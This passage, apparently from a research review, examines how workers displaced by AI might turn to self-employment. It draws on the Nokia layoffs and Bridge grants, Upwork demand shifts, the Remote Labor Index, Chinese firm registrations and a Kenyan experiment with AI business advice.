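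Savings determine how long a new founder can wait for customers. Displaced Canadians were about 5 percentage points more likely than similar workers to draw on their retirement savings after the layoff, so many were short of cash just when a business would have needed it. How long a founder can hold out depends on the whole household's budget:

months she can last = savings ÷ (monthly household spending − partner's income − business income)

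Suppose she has $18,000, her household spends $5,000 a month and the business brings in $1,500 a month. On her own, she can last about five months. If a partner brings home $2,500 a month, half of what the household spends, she can last 18 months, which more than triples the time she has to build up the business.

*Spouses and Entrepreneurship* (Galindo da Fonseca and Berubé, 2019) identifies three ways in which being married can make someone more or less likely to start a business. A partner's wage, for instance, makes it safer to try a business, but it also allows a longer search for a good job.

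There is less evidence on age. In Babina's data, people who joined founding teams were about four years younger than their colleagues on average, but distress at the employer pushed older workers into start-ups as well. Neither finding shows which age groups do well. Older workers have had longer to build savings and contacts, but they have fewer years to recover if the business fails and may find it harder to get another job.

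### Which exposed workers have these resources?

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre of the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates how well American workers could cope if AI displaced them. It scores occupations on "adaptive capacity", which combines workers' savings, their age, how well their skills transfer to other occupations, and the population density of the places where they live, since larger local labour markets offer more jobs.

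Occupations with high AI exposure tend to have high adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million (71 percent) are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million (16 percent) are in occupations with low adaptive capacity, and most of them do clerical and administrative work. Adaptive capacity is averaged across each occupation, so a financial analyst with large debts and no savings still counts as adaptable.

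The index measures how easily people could move to another job, which overlaps only partly with how well they would do in self-employment. Savings help with both. Population density probably matters less for freelancers who can work for clients anywhere. Age could help or hurt. The index also leaves out management experience, a partner's income and former colleagues who have run businesses. A 58-year-old tax adviser who knows a hundred local business owners might score worse on the index than a 30-year-old data analyst but be much better placed to work for herself.

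Transferable skills may also be worth less than the index implies. A market researcher scores well if her skills would suit her to be a business analyst or a copywriter, but AI can do much of the work in those occupations too. The advantage that Dal-Ri found for people who stay in a familiar industry may shrink for the same reason. High skill was not enough to protect workers displaced from Nokia. *The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse* (Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues, 2024) found that they were more likely to be unemployed three years later than similar workers from other firms.

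Prospects for self-employment can differ widely even within one company. Suppose an employer closes its finance department. The finance director has run a team, knows the company's bankers and suppliers, and has probably saved enough to live on for a year. She could offer to manage the finances of several small firms that each need her only a day or two a week. The payroll clerk has mostly dealt with people inside the company, and her savings may last two months. Small firms also need payroll done, but they can buy software for it.

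The Canadian results are somewhat encouraging for the clerk. Among unincorporated founders, when each group is compared with voluntary founders, the best-paid quarter did only about $500 a year better than the worst-paid quarter, with a margin of error of roughly $8,400 in either direction. Low rank at the old employer was therefore not a large handicap in small, simple businesses. But d'Astous and colleagues give no separate results for office work. Most of the extra self-employment income after the layoffs was in a tax category that groups consultants with shops, tradespeople and repair businesses. To follow those founders, a clerk might have to learn a trade first, and she would need money to live on while she trained.

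## What happened to the engineers Nokia laid off?

About 9 percent of the graduates who left Nokia in its mass layoffs of 2009 to 2012 started a business, compared with 3 to 4 percent of similar workers who left other Finnish firms at the same time. Nokia gave its departing workers far more money and help than most laid-off workers get, and many of them were engineers in an industry that was growing worldwide. The case is a rough guide to how many skilled workers start businesses when conditions are good.

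### The layoffs and the Bridge programme

At the end of 2007 Nokia held half of the world market for mobile phones and employed about 23,000 people in Finland. Apple had launched the iPhone that summer, and Google's Android followed in November. Nokia never caught up with either, and in 2014 it sold its phone business to Microsoft. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues put its Finnish staff at around 5,000 by 2013, which looks too low. *Nokiasta lähteneet ryhtyivät innolla yrittäjiksi ja bisnesenkeleiksi* (Rouvinen, Breznitz and Pajarinen, 2025) and the BBC's *The upside to being let go by Nokia* both give 10,600 for that year. Rouvinen and colleagues' figure falls to 6,800 in 2014, when thousands of staff moved to Microsoft.

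About 11,800 people left in seven rounds of layoffs between February 2009 and August 2012. Only about half had degrees, and many of the others had assembled phones. People who agreed to leave before a round of negotiations ended usually received 6 to 18 months' salary, depending on how long they had worked there.

In early 2011 Nokia added a support programme called Bridge. When Nokia closed a German factory three years earlier, there were large demonstrations and calls for a boycott, and it wanted to handle the Finnish cuts better. Staff could choose among five paths: a different job at Nokia, help with finding a job elsewhere, support for starting a business, training, or a plan of their own.

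Laid-off employees who chose to start a business could get a grant of €10,000 to €25,000 each from Nokia's Bridge program, for up to four founders per firm. A local Bridge team judged the business plans and gave more to firms it expected to grow. Founders had to work full time in the business for at least a year, and Nokia took no stake. About 5,000 people in Finland joined Bridge, and 550 of them founded more than 400 firms. About 40 percent of the firms were in information and communications technology and 30 percent in professional services and consulting. One former Nokia employee in Oulu co-founded QuietOn, which makes noise-cancelling earplugs for sleeping, according to VentureBeat's *Surviving Nokia*.

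Few of these founders said they had no other choice. *How a laid-off employee becomes an entrepreneur* (Kang, Rannikko and Tornikoski) analysed 153 replies to a 2013 survey of Bridge founders. Forty-one percent said they had long wanted to be entrepreneurs and now had the chance, while 12 percent saw a business as their only way out of unemployment. Yet 71 percent had spent two months or less on their business plan. Senior Nokia staff helped to design the survey and fewer than half of the founders answered it, so the results may be too favourable.

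### How many started a business?

Barrios-Fernández and colleagues linked Finnish records of jobs, taxes and companies, and Nokia allowed them to identify its former staff. Their comparison group came from 269 other firms that began layoff talks within two months of one of Nokia's rounds. They matched the two groups on age, sex, education, field of study, length of service, region and immigrant status, which left 9,736 people from Nokia and 12,521 from the other firms.

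Unlike in most mass-layoff studies, the comparison workers had also lost their jobs, so the results show how leaving Nokia differed from leaving another firm, not how much workers lost by being laid off. The records also don't separate dismissed workers from those who volunteered to leave. Some volunteers may have taken the money because they already had a business in mind, in which case the 9 percent would be too high for workers who are dismissed.

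Nokia's lead was entirely among graduates. Workers without a degree started businesses at about the same rate as their matches, 3 to 4 percent.

Rouvinen and colleagues used a broader definition and studied a larger group, the 22,344 people who left Nokia for any reason between 2008 and 2014. Of these, 8.27 percent became entrepreneurs or business angels, compared with 4.96 percent of those who left nine other large technology firms. Without business angels, who own at least a tenth of a company they don't work in, the rates are 5.2 and 3.0 percent. Only 2.3 percent of the Nokia leavers worked for themselves without a limited company, as many freelancers do, compared with 1.7 percent of those who left the other firms.

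### Jobs and income afterwards

Most of the graduates found another employer, but three years after the layoffs more of them were unemployed than in business.

| Three years after the layoffs | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Working for another employer | 58.7% | 67.5% |
| Unemployed | 24.7% | 15.1% |
| Running a business they had started | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| Outside the labour force | 11.8% | 5.9% |

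The rest were studying or back at Nokia. Across graduates and non-graduates combined, former Nokia workers were about five percentage points more likely than their matches to be unemployed at that point. The next table shows the average gaps over the whole period after the layoffs.

| Nokia workers compared with matched workers | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | +3.8 points | +1.7 points (could be chance) |
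| Employed | −2.2 points (could be chance) | −4.8 points |
| Running a business they had started | −0.5 points (could be chance) | +4.7 points |
| Yearly income, including benefits | −6% | −11% |

Among graduates, the shortfall in employment and the surplus in business are almost the same size. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues conclude that graduates who had trouble finding jobs started firms instead. But the figures would look the same if many of the founders could have found jobs and preferred the grant and the severance money. In that case, their businesses replaced jobs and kept few people out of unemployment.

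Graduates from Nokia lost more income relative to their matches than non-graduates did, but their own income did not fall by more. The estimates add up to a fall of about 17 percent in these graduates' yearly income after inflation, compared with 7 percent for matched graduates. Non-graduates from Nokia lost about 19 percent and their matches 13 percent.

Much of the extra loss may come from losing Nokia's high pay. Before the layoffs, its workers earned about 10 percent more than their matches, and five years afterwards the two groups earned about the same. A glut of phone engineers probably doesn't explain the extra loss, because Barrios-Fernández and colleagues still found larger losses among Nokia's workers when they compared people in similar occupations. A glut could still have hurt engineers from every firm, but a comparison between two groups of engineers can't show that.

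The study doesn't report founders' incomes separately, so r, the share of the old salary that their businesses replaced, is unknown. Low incomes among founders could explain part of the graduates' extra loss, because the estimate averages incomes on a logarithmic scale, which gives very low incomes a lot of weight. If the extra founders drew a quarter of what they would otherwise have earned, that alone would account for about half of the 11 percent. This is plausible because new owners often pay themselves little and leave money in the company, but nobody has checked it.

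Ali-Yrkkö, Kuosmanen and Pajarinen (2022), in *Structural change in the ICT sector*, followed 21,330 people who left Nokia between 2009 and 2014. The share working rose from 62 percent after one year to 68 percent after three years and 77 percent by 2017. These figures include the self-employed and people who moved to Microsoft or an outsourcing firm without a break, so they overstate the prospects of someone who had to look for work. With education, position and other characteristics held equal, people aged 55 to 59 were 49 percentage points less likely to be working after three years than those under 30.

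### What did the grants add?

*Nokia's bridge program*, Future Skills Centre's summary of a Harvard case study, credits Bridge with 1,000 new companies worldwide and reports that 60 percent of employees knew their next step on the day they left. Neither number has a comparison group.

Barrios-Fernández and colleagues compared workers who left Nokia with their matches before and after Bridge began. Graduates who left Nokia were 3.5 percentage points more likely than their matches to start a business before Bridge and 5.4 points more likely afterwards, which suggests that Bridge added about two points. The margin of error runs from about −1 to +5 points. Four alternative versions of the estimate range from 0.5 to 3.9 points, and two of them rule out zero, so a small positive effect is more likely than none. There was no sign of an effect among workers without a degree.

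Most of Nokia's lead therefore came before the grants existed. Severance pay is a likely reason, since the earlier leavers received it too, but Nokia may also have hired more people interested in business, which the matching could not account for.

Bridge did not visibly help people find jobs. People who left Nokia had slightly lower unemployment than the workers they were matched with before the programme, and higher unemployment after it. This is only weak evidence that Bridge did harm, because the later rounds of layoffs were larger and came when Nokia was giving up its own phone software.

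Bridge's start-up grants cost €10.6 million in Finland. If the programme's effect was two percentage points, it created about 60 firms that would not otherwise have existed, at roughly €177,000 each. More than 400 firms came through the programme, so on this estimate about 85 percent of them would have started without it. The cost per extra firm would be about €90,000 if the effect was 3.9 points and €700,000 if it was 0.5. The comparison workers could also apply for a Finnish state grant of about €700 a month, so the estimate compares Bridge's generous help with modest help, rather than with none.

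By the study's estimate, the extra firms provided 9,332 months of employment over eight years, at a cost of €1,136 per month. That is cheap if the people they hired would otherwise have been out of work and the firms took no customers from competitors, but the calculation doesn't test either condition.

### How the new firms did

About 40 percent of the firms that former Nokia workers founded were still operating after eight years, about ten percentage points less than in the comparison groups. The survivors had similar revenue, staff and productivity to firms founded by other displaced workers, and to new Finnish firms in general. The average survivor employed just over four people, and fewer than 3 percent employed more than 40. The study compared only a few hundred firms, so it could have missed moderate differences.

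Barrios-Fernández and colleagues also counted closed firms as poor performers, to allow for the Nokia firms' lower survival, and the results changed little. They report that the survival gap disappears among firms in Nokia's own line of business, which would be useful for displaced workers to know if it were right. But their estimates imply, implausibly, that every firm in those industries survived for eight years, whoever founded it, perhaps because the records give an industry only for firms that lasted.

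Rouvinen and colleagues are more optimistic about growth. Start-ups with founders from Nokia were less likely to last three years (80 percent did, against 88 percent of other start-ups), but the survivors' revenue grew 16 percent faster. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the evidence is much stronger for start-ups with founders who had worked in research and development, where the difference was 50 percent. Even these firms did not add staff any faster on average. Among people who worked for themselves without a company, those from Nokia were about as likely as others to still be in business after three years (70 percent against 69 percent).

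### How close a precedent is it?

The Nokia engineers had most of what research on displaced founders suggests a person needs to start a firm. They had up to 18 months' pay, a grant if their plan was sound, and often a former employer willing to do business with them. Kang and colleagues found that 45 percent of the Bridge start-ups had a business relationship with Nokia. Still, more than nine in ten Bridge graduates did not start a firm. An analyst who loses her job to software will usually have less financial support, and her old employer will have less reason to buy her services because the software now does that work.

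The engineers' skills were also still in demand after the layoffs, because the smartphones that customers preferred to Nokia's needed software too. About half of the Bridge start-ups were in ICT and mobile applications. AI could instead reduce demand for the skills themselves, and at many employers at once. It could also make it harder to get hired by another company, as most of the Nokia leavers did. Ali-Yrkkö and colleagues found that 60 percent of the leavers hired by companies by 2017 were working outside ICT, and those other industries can use AI as well.

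In some respects Nokia's workers faced harder conditions than workers displaced by AI might. The layoffs hit a small country in the years after a financial crisis, and 42 percent of the leavers lived in the region around Turku, where many people were looking for work at the same time. Job losses from AI may be spread more evenly across places. The share who turn to self-employment could also exceed 9 percent, because more people will probably try to work for themselves if employers stop hiring.

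If AI displaced 100,000 graduates and they fared exactly as those Nokia laid off did, about 9,000 would be running their own firms three years later and 15,000 would be unemployed. Even that outcome would require other employers to hire 67,500 of them.

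## Are there still buyers for freelance cognitive work?

Clients still pay for most kinds of freelance cognitive work, but they post fewer jobs than they used to on Upwork, one of the largest online marketplaces for it. The decline is steepest in writing and data work. Studies of mass layoffs provide little evidence about how displaced workers fare when customers also stop buying their kind of work.

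### When a whole occupation loses work

When a translation agency closes, its clients still have documents to translate. Suppose 100 translators share 5,000 documents a year, 50 each, and an agency that employs 20 of them closes. Those 20 can join other agencies or sell directly to the clients. If clients instead start using AI for 40 percent of their documents, only 3,000 are left, enough for 60 translators. A laid-off translator can't avoid this problem by going freelance, because she would be competing for the same 3,000 documents.

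Cheaper translation might also lead clients to order more of it:

work for people = total work ordered × share that clients still give to people

If clients order twice as many translations and give half of them to human translators, those translators have as much work as before, though perhaps at lower prices. Freelance platforms are a good place to look for such changes because a client who no longer needs a freelancer just stops posting jobs, while an employer has to dismiss someone or wait for them to leave.

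### The first studies

*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compared postings for writing and coding jobs, which AI could partly do, with postings for jobs that need more manual work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) reports its main results. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, writing and coding postings had fallen by 21 percent relative to the manual jobs. Postings for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. Both declines are relative, so they would overstate the loss if clients moved the money they saved on writing to jobs in the comparison group, such as video editing.

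Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed individual freelancers on Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, those in the most affected occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. A strong record did not protect them, and there were signs that top-rated freelancers lost more. This is bad news for displaced professionals, who usually count on their experience to set them apart.

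Teutloff and co-authors (2025) sorted freelance job postings into 116 skill groups. Demand for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 percent below its earlier trend, with the sharpest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24 percent, and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled. But clients wanted fewer beginners, even in work that AI was expected to complement.

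All three studies describe the effects of early models. A more recent study, by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, covers 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7 percent. Freelancers' education, job history, ratings and other signs of skill became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. A good record still keeps most of its value, but an engineer with 20 years' experience has slightly less advantage over a lower bidder.

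### What clients stopped buying

Small jobs have declined most. In early 2026, Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Vollna, a company that tracks Upwork postings, found that postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32 percent in writing, 27 percent in IT and networking, and 20 percent in translation. In the first half of 2026, postings fell by 19.1 percent overall and by 29.3 percent for entry-level work. These counts can't show how much of the decline is due to AI, a weak economy, or clients moving to other platforms.

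Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, looked more closely at which work people now do with AI. The team, from OpenAI and Upwork, used an AI classifier to sort 36,896 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's job categories. Content writing and business writing made up about a quarter of the conversations but less than 2 percent of Upwork postings. For each category, they measured how far its use leaned towards AI:

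AI intensity = log(share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 ÷ share of Upwork postings in early 2023)

In 43 of 63 Upwork categories, the change was consistent with replacement by ChatGPT, because the category's share of postings fell where AI intensity was high or rose where it was low. Another 14 lost share despite low intensity, and 6 gained share despite high intensity, so replacement explains at most part of the change. The measure of AI intensity is also rough, because the conversations it is based on came from individual consumer accounts and included personal tasks, many of which nobody would have hired a freelancer to do.

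A category can gain share while the number of jobs in it falls. The table combines the shares that Chin and colleagues report with the 19.1 percent overall decline that Huxiu reports. It assumes that both sources cover the same postings and the same two half-years, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Category | Share of postings, first half of 2025 | Share of postings, first half of 2026 | Implied change in number of postings |
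|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile app development | 5.54% | 7.81% | +14% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | −6% |
| Software testing | 8.12% | 8.70% | −13% |
| Digital marketing | 8.32% | 8.51% | −17% |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | 3.96% | 3.80% | −22% |
| Virtual assistance | 3.39% | 3.20% | −24% |
| Financial planning | 0.47% | 0.37% | −36% |
| Data entry and transcription | 1.39% | 1.09% | −37% |
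| Data analysis | 1.07% | 0.78% | −41% |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −44% |

Of these ten categories, only mobile app development grew by this estimate. Bookkeeping did only slightly worse than the market as a whole, so a displaced accountant would have faced a much smaller decline than a copywriter or data analyst. Demand can also diverge within an occupation. Web development lost almost two percentage points of share, more than any other category, while mobile development gained the most. Spending probably fell by less than the number of postings, since small jobs have disappeared first.

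### What clients now ask for

Some of the demand has moved to work that involves AI. Chin and colleagues call a posting AI-related if it calls for AI skills, requires AI tools or involves improving AI output. They compared these postings with others in the same category and month.

| | AI-related postings compared with others |
|---|---|
| Budget for fixed-price projects | 52% higher |
| Hourly rate offered | About 1.5% higher |
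| Hours worked in the first 90 days, if hired by the hour | 41% more |

Freelancers who win AI-related contracts seem to get more work from each client at almost the same hourly pay. That still helps someone newly self-employed, because billing more days lowers the day rate she needs. But the comparison doesn't show that AI made the projects larger, and a posted budget may differ from what the client pays.

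Pay for this work may be falling. On Upwork, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in the year to early 2026, while average revenue per contract fell by 13 percent, according to Huxiu. This is compatible with the larger budgets that Chin and colleagues found, since AI-related projects can pay more than other projects but less than they did a year earlier.

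Clients are also combining tasks in new ways. Chin and colleagues counted a pair of tasks within a posting as uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI. Uncommon pairs made up 8.4 percent of the pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4 percent in others. Nearly all joined two tasks that clients had often bought before, but seldom together. A client might now want someone to generate video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics, or to build a chatbot and connect it to an existing app. Within AI-related work, marketing automation and video production gained share between 2023 and 2025, while AI-generated writing lost it.

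Freelancers can try to move to work that is still in demand. Yiu and co-authors (2026), cited by Chin and colleagues, found that the more exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts. Skills tied to one field made the move harder. A displaced specialist could have the same difficulty, and would have no history on the platform to help her.

### Freelancers in Bangladesh and Kenya

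Interviews help explain how AI lowers freelancers' earnings even when clients still hire them. Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Twenty-one used generative AI for work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Most of those 16 expected it to replace other people, such as beginners or freelancers in other fields.

Hasan calls their situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so when a task takes less time, its price soon falls. One freelancer said his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, and that people now did it for one to three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and design templates. Another said clients offered her less because they could do the job with AI too. Clients can say this whether or not it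 is true, so prices could fall even for work that AI does badly.

Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, and 25 were students, so the interviews show how this can happen but not how often. The freelancers also compete for the same foreign clients as displaced American or European designers, whose living costs are far higher.

Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, examined four kinds of freelance work (writing, virtual assistance, transcription, and web and software development). His model scores how much AI changes the tasks and, separately, how much it threatens freelancers' livelihoods. All four scored high on the first measure but lower on the second, partly because AI also saves time on the unpaid tasks that take up much of a freelancer's day. That helps only freelancers who can still find paid work. Latif compared the scores with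 a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi and 20 follow-up interviews, which also found changes in how freelancers worked, along with growing competition.

### How much freelance work can AI do?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete entire freelance projects. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly bought as work samples from experienced Upwork freelancers. The projects include animations, architectural drawings, product designs and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

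The AI gets the same brief and files as the professional did. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best system scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent, but on only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete, according to The Decoder. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives Fable 5 a score of 15.8 percent. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), citing Anthropic's comparisons, reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November. That is about twice the scores of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (21.3 percent) and OpenAI's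 GPT-6 Astra (20.8 percent).

Some of the rise came from better testing conditions. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the first systems had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July the models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise drafts. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored only 8.3 and 6.3 percent in July with much the same set-up, so better conditions explain only part of Fable 5's score. Fable 5 did have a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two.

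AI can take business from freelancers even if it fails at most projects. Let q be the chance that it succeeds, H the freelancer's price and a the cost of an attempt, including the client's time to write the brief and check the result. A client who tries AI first, and hires the freelancer only if it fails, expects to pay:

expected cost = a + (1 − q) × H

Trying AI before hiring a freelancer lowers a client's expected cost whenever the attempt costs less than the freelancer's price multiplied by the chance that AI succeeds. For a $200 project, a 2.5 percent chance of success justifies spending up to $5 on an attempt, while a 41.3 percent chance justifies about $83. Clients also learn which jobs AI does well and will try it sooner for those. Freelancers then mostly see the projects at which AI has failed.

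Taking on longer projects may not protect freelancers. The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can finish some programming tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still fail at tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

### What the index leaves out

The Remote Labor Index is a poor guide to much office work, because its projects come from only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and mostly produce visual or audio work. OpenAI's GDPval is closer to office work, covering 44 occupations and consisting mainly of research and writing. By February 2026 the best model matched or beat professionals on 74 percent of GDPval tasks, according to Brand and Burnham, when the top score on the index was 4 percent. Displaced analysts and administrators may therefore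 face more competition from AI than the index suggests.

The index may also overstate how easily AI could replace a freelancer, because it leaves out much of her work, including finding the client, agreeing a price and working out what the client wants. The brief contains all the necessary information, and the AI never has to ask a question or respond to feedback. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists further exclusions, including customer service, tutoring and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

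AI does worse when it has to work like a colleague. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee.

The index also assumes that experts check the work. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model and render a bathroom. It produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid and found the problem only when a builder needed the measurements. AI is not yet a good substitute for expert checkers. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the 6.25 percent that human evaluators accepted.

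### What can displaced workers still sell?

Displaced workers can still sell the part of a job that clients can't do with AI. One developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI tools, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior person to finish it. A laid-off senior engineer could do that work. The engineer would be paid for only part of the project, though, and that part may shrink as models improve.

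Clients may also pay for someone who can tell whether AI's work is right and who will take responsibility if it isn't. Corporate law and immigration law both gained share on Upwork in the year to mid-2026, even though people often ask ChatGPT for advice. One possible explanation is that clients want a lawyer to be responsible for the work, but Chin and colleagues did not test it.

Prospects are worse for people whose old job was mainly producing text, entering data or preparing routine analyses. Clients still buy these services, but the number of postings is falling quickly, and the remaining buyers care more about price. A junior copywriter would probably need other skills as well to earn a living on a platform.

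Platform data also cover only part of the market. Buyers on platforms are mostly hiring strangers, and they can compare bids from all over the world. A tax adviser who takes on former clients may never post a profile. She competes less on price, and platform data are of little use in judging whether demand for people like her is falling.

Workers without such contacts have to start without ratings on a platform. Freelancers have traditionally earned their first ratings with small, simple jobs, but entry-level work fell from nearly 15 percent of Upwork postings in 2024 to less than 9 percent in 2025. An experienced analyst may be able to do the larger projects that clients still post but have trouble getting the first few reviews she needs to be hired.

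## Does AI make it easier to live from a small business?

AI reduces demand for some freelance services, but it also lets founders avoid paying for them. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more people have started small businesses, and AI is probably one of the reasons. There is much less evidence that the new founders earn a living from their businesses.

### The optimistic case

A founder used to need a developer for the website, a freelancer for the copy, an agency for the advertisements and someone to answer the phone and keep the books. Now AI can draft all of this for a monthly subscription, as Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, points out. When it costs less to start, a business needs fewer customers to break even:

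customers needed = cost of starting ÷ yearly profit per customer

Suppose a laid-off payroll manager wants to sell small firms a tool that checks their payroll for errors, at $30 a month. If a developer charges $40,000 to build it, she needs about 110 customers for a year to cover his fee. If she can build it with AI for $2,000, she needs six. The lower cost makes it worth trying ideas with too few buyers to justify $40,000. If the tool fails, she also still has most of her severance pay.

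AI could also widen the range of things one person can do. The economist Edward Lazear argued that founders need to be reasonably good at many things, while employees can specialise. Many displaced office workers have spent years specialising. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 studies, describes a field experiment in which professionals developing new product ideas alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with it both groups combined the two.

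A consultant has less to gain from cheaper services because she buys few of them. The analyst who used to earn $90,000 had to charge $783 a day, with $6,000 a year in expenses and 150 billed days. Halving her expenses lowers that rate only to $763. If AI instead saves her 20 days of unpaid administration a year, the rate falls to $691, but only if clients buy those extra days.

### More small firms in China

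Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, found that generative AI increased the number of new firms in China, especially small ones. They mapped 12.8 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024 onto cells of about 5 square kilometres. They compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with other cells in the same city, before and after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but some people used it anyway, and Chinese companies soon released similar models.

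After the release, the number of new firms per quarter rose by about five more in cells with AI patents than in cells without them. Over two years, this adds up to roughly 410,000 firms, or 6 percent of all those founded in China. The whole increase came from firms with registered capital below 1 million yuan, while the number of larger new firms fell. Retail and business services gained the most.

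The 6 percent depends heavily on a few cells with very many new firms. When Cai and colleagues capped extreme values, the estimate fell from five extra firms to 3.7 or 2.5, depending on the method. With 2.5 extra firms, the 6 percent would fall to 3 percent.

Other changes may explain part of the increase. China lifted its Covid restrictions in December 2022, which probably helped shops and services in busy districts, where AI patents are also more common. A company law that took effect in July 2024 required owners to pay in their declared capital within five years, so some may have declared less, which would have put their firms in the "small" group. But cells with many patents in other fields had little comparable increase, so faster recovery in busy districts is a less likely explanation.

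Cai and colleagues also conclude that AI makes up for a lack of experience and partners. The evidence is consistent with this, but the changes are tiny. The share of founders who had started another firm in the previous three years fell by 0.4 percentage points, from 27.5 percent, and the average number of shareholders fell by 1.4 percent.

These results are only indirect evidence about displaced workers who go into business alone. Cai and colleagues counted registrations, not sales or income, and excluded individual household businesses, the Chinese legal form closest to solo self-employment.

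*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports that entry by solo founders grew nearly 90 percent more than entry by teams between 2022 and 2025. Teams still led among the highest-ranked ventures, so AI may help people launch a product alone more than it helps them compete with the best teams.

### Engineers and researchers in the United States

Among American workers in industries that use AI heavily, those with technical experience have shown the clearest rise in starting businesses. In *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, Yan and Zhou (2026) searched the profiles of about 950,000 LinkedIn users for job titles such as founder, owner or chief executive. They grouped people by how much AI their industry used, based on the jobs they had held before ChatGPT's release, and by whether they had worked in research, engineering or software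 development.

| Extra increase in AI-heavy industries after ChatGPT's release | Researchers and engineers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share who were founders | +0.119 points | +0.016 points (could be chance) |
| Share founding their first firm, per quarter | +0.026 points | +0.003 points (could be chance) |

The second row is an increase of about half for researchers and engineers, from a base of 0.054 percent starting a firm each quarter. That is only about 10 extra founders a year for every 10,000 people. The effect was near zero for those with less than 5 years of technical experience and strongest for those with 5 to 14 years.

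Yan and Zhou conclude that AI makes technical experience more valuable to founders. Layoffs could also be part of the explanation, since technology companies cut many engineers in late 2022 and 2023. A laid-off engineer may call herself a founder on LinkedIn while looking for work, and the data don't show whether her firm has any customers.

Comparing industries could also miss some of AI's benefits. A former office manager who opens a flower shop can use AI for her accounts whatever industry she came from. If AI helps people from every industry equally, the comparison won't show it. The share of founders without a technical background rose after 2022, but by about the same amount in AI-heavy industries as elsewhere, so the cause could be AI or something unrelated.

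Cai and colleagues found more newcomers in the Chinese data, and Yan and Zhou found more experienced people in the American data. These results are compatible because the same person can be both. An engineer with ten years in her field who has never run a company counts as a newcomer in the first dataset and an experienced researcher in the second. She is also better placed than most displaced office workers, few of whom have worked in engineering or research.

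### AI advice for Kenyan businesses

The best evidence on how AI affects people who already run a business comes from a randomised experiment reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The businesses included fast-food joints, poultry farms and internet cafés.

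About half of the owners, chosen at random, could ask an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide. Earlier research had found that this kind of help has almost no effect. Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners' sales and profits three times before the experiment and four times in the two months after it began.

On average, the assistant made no measurable difference, but its effect depended on how well the owner's business had been doing beforehand. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made the weaker half do nearly 10 percent worse and may have made the stronger half do over 15 percent better. The gain is less certain than the loss; in the 2024 version, its margin of error just includes zero.

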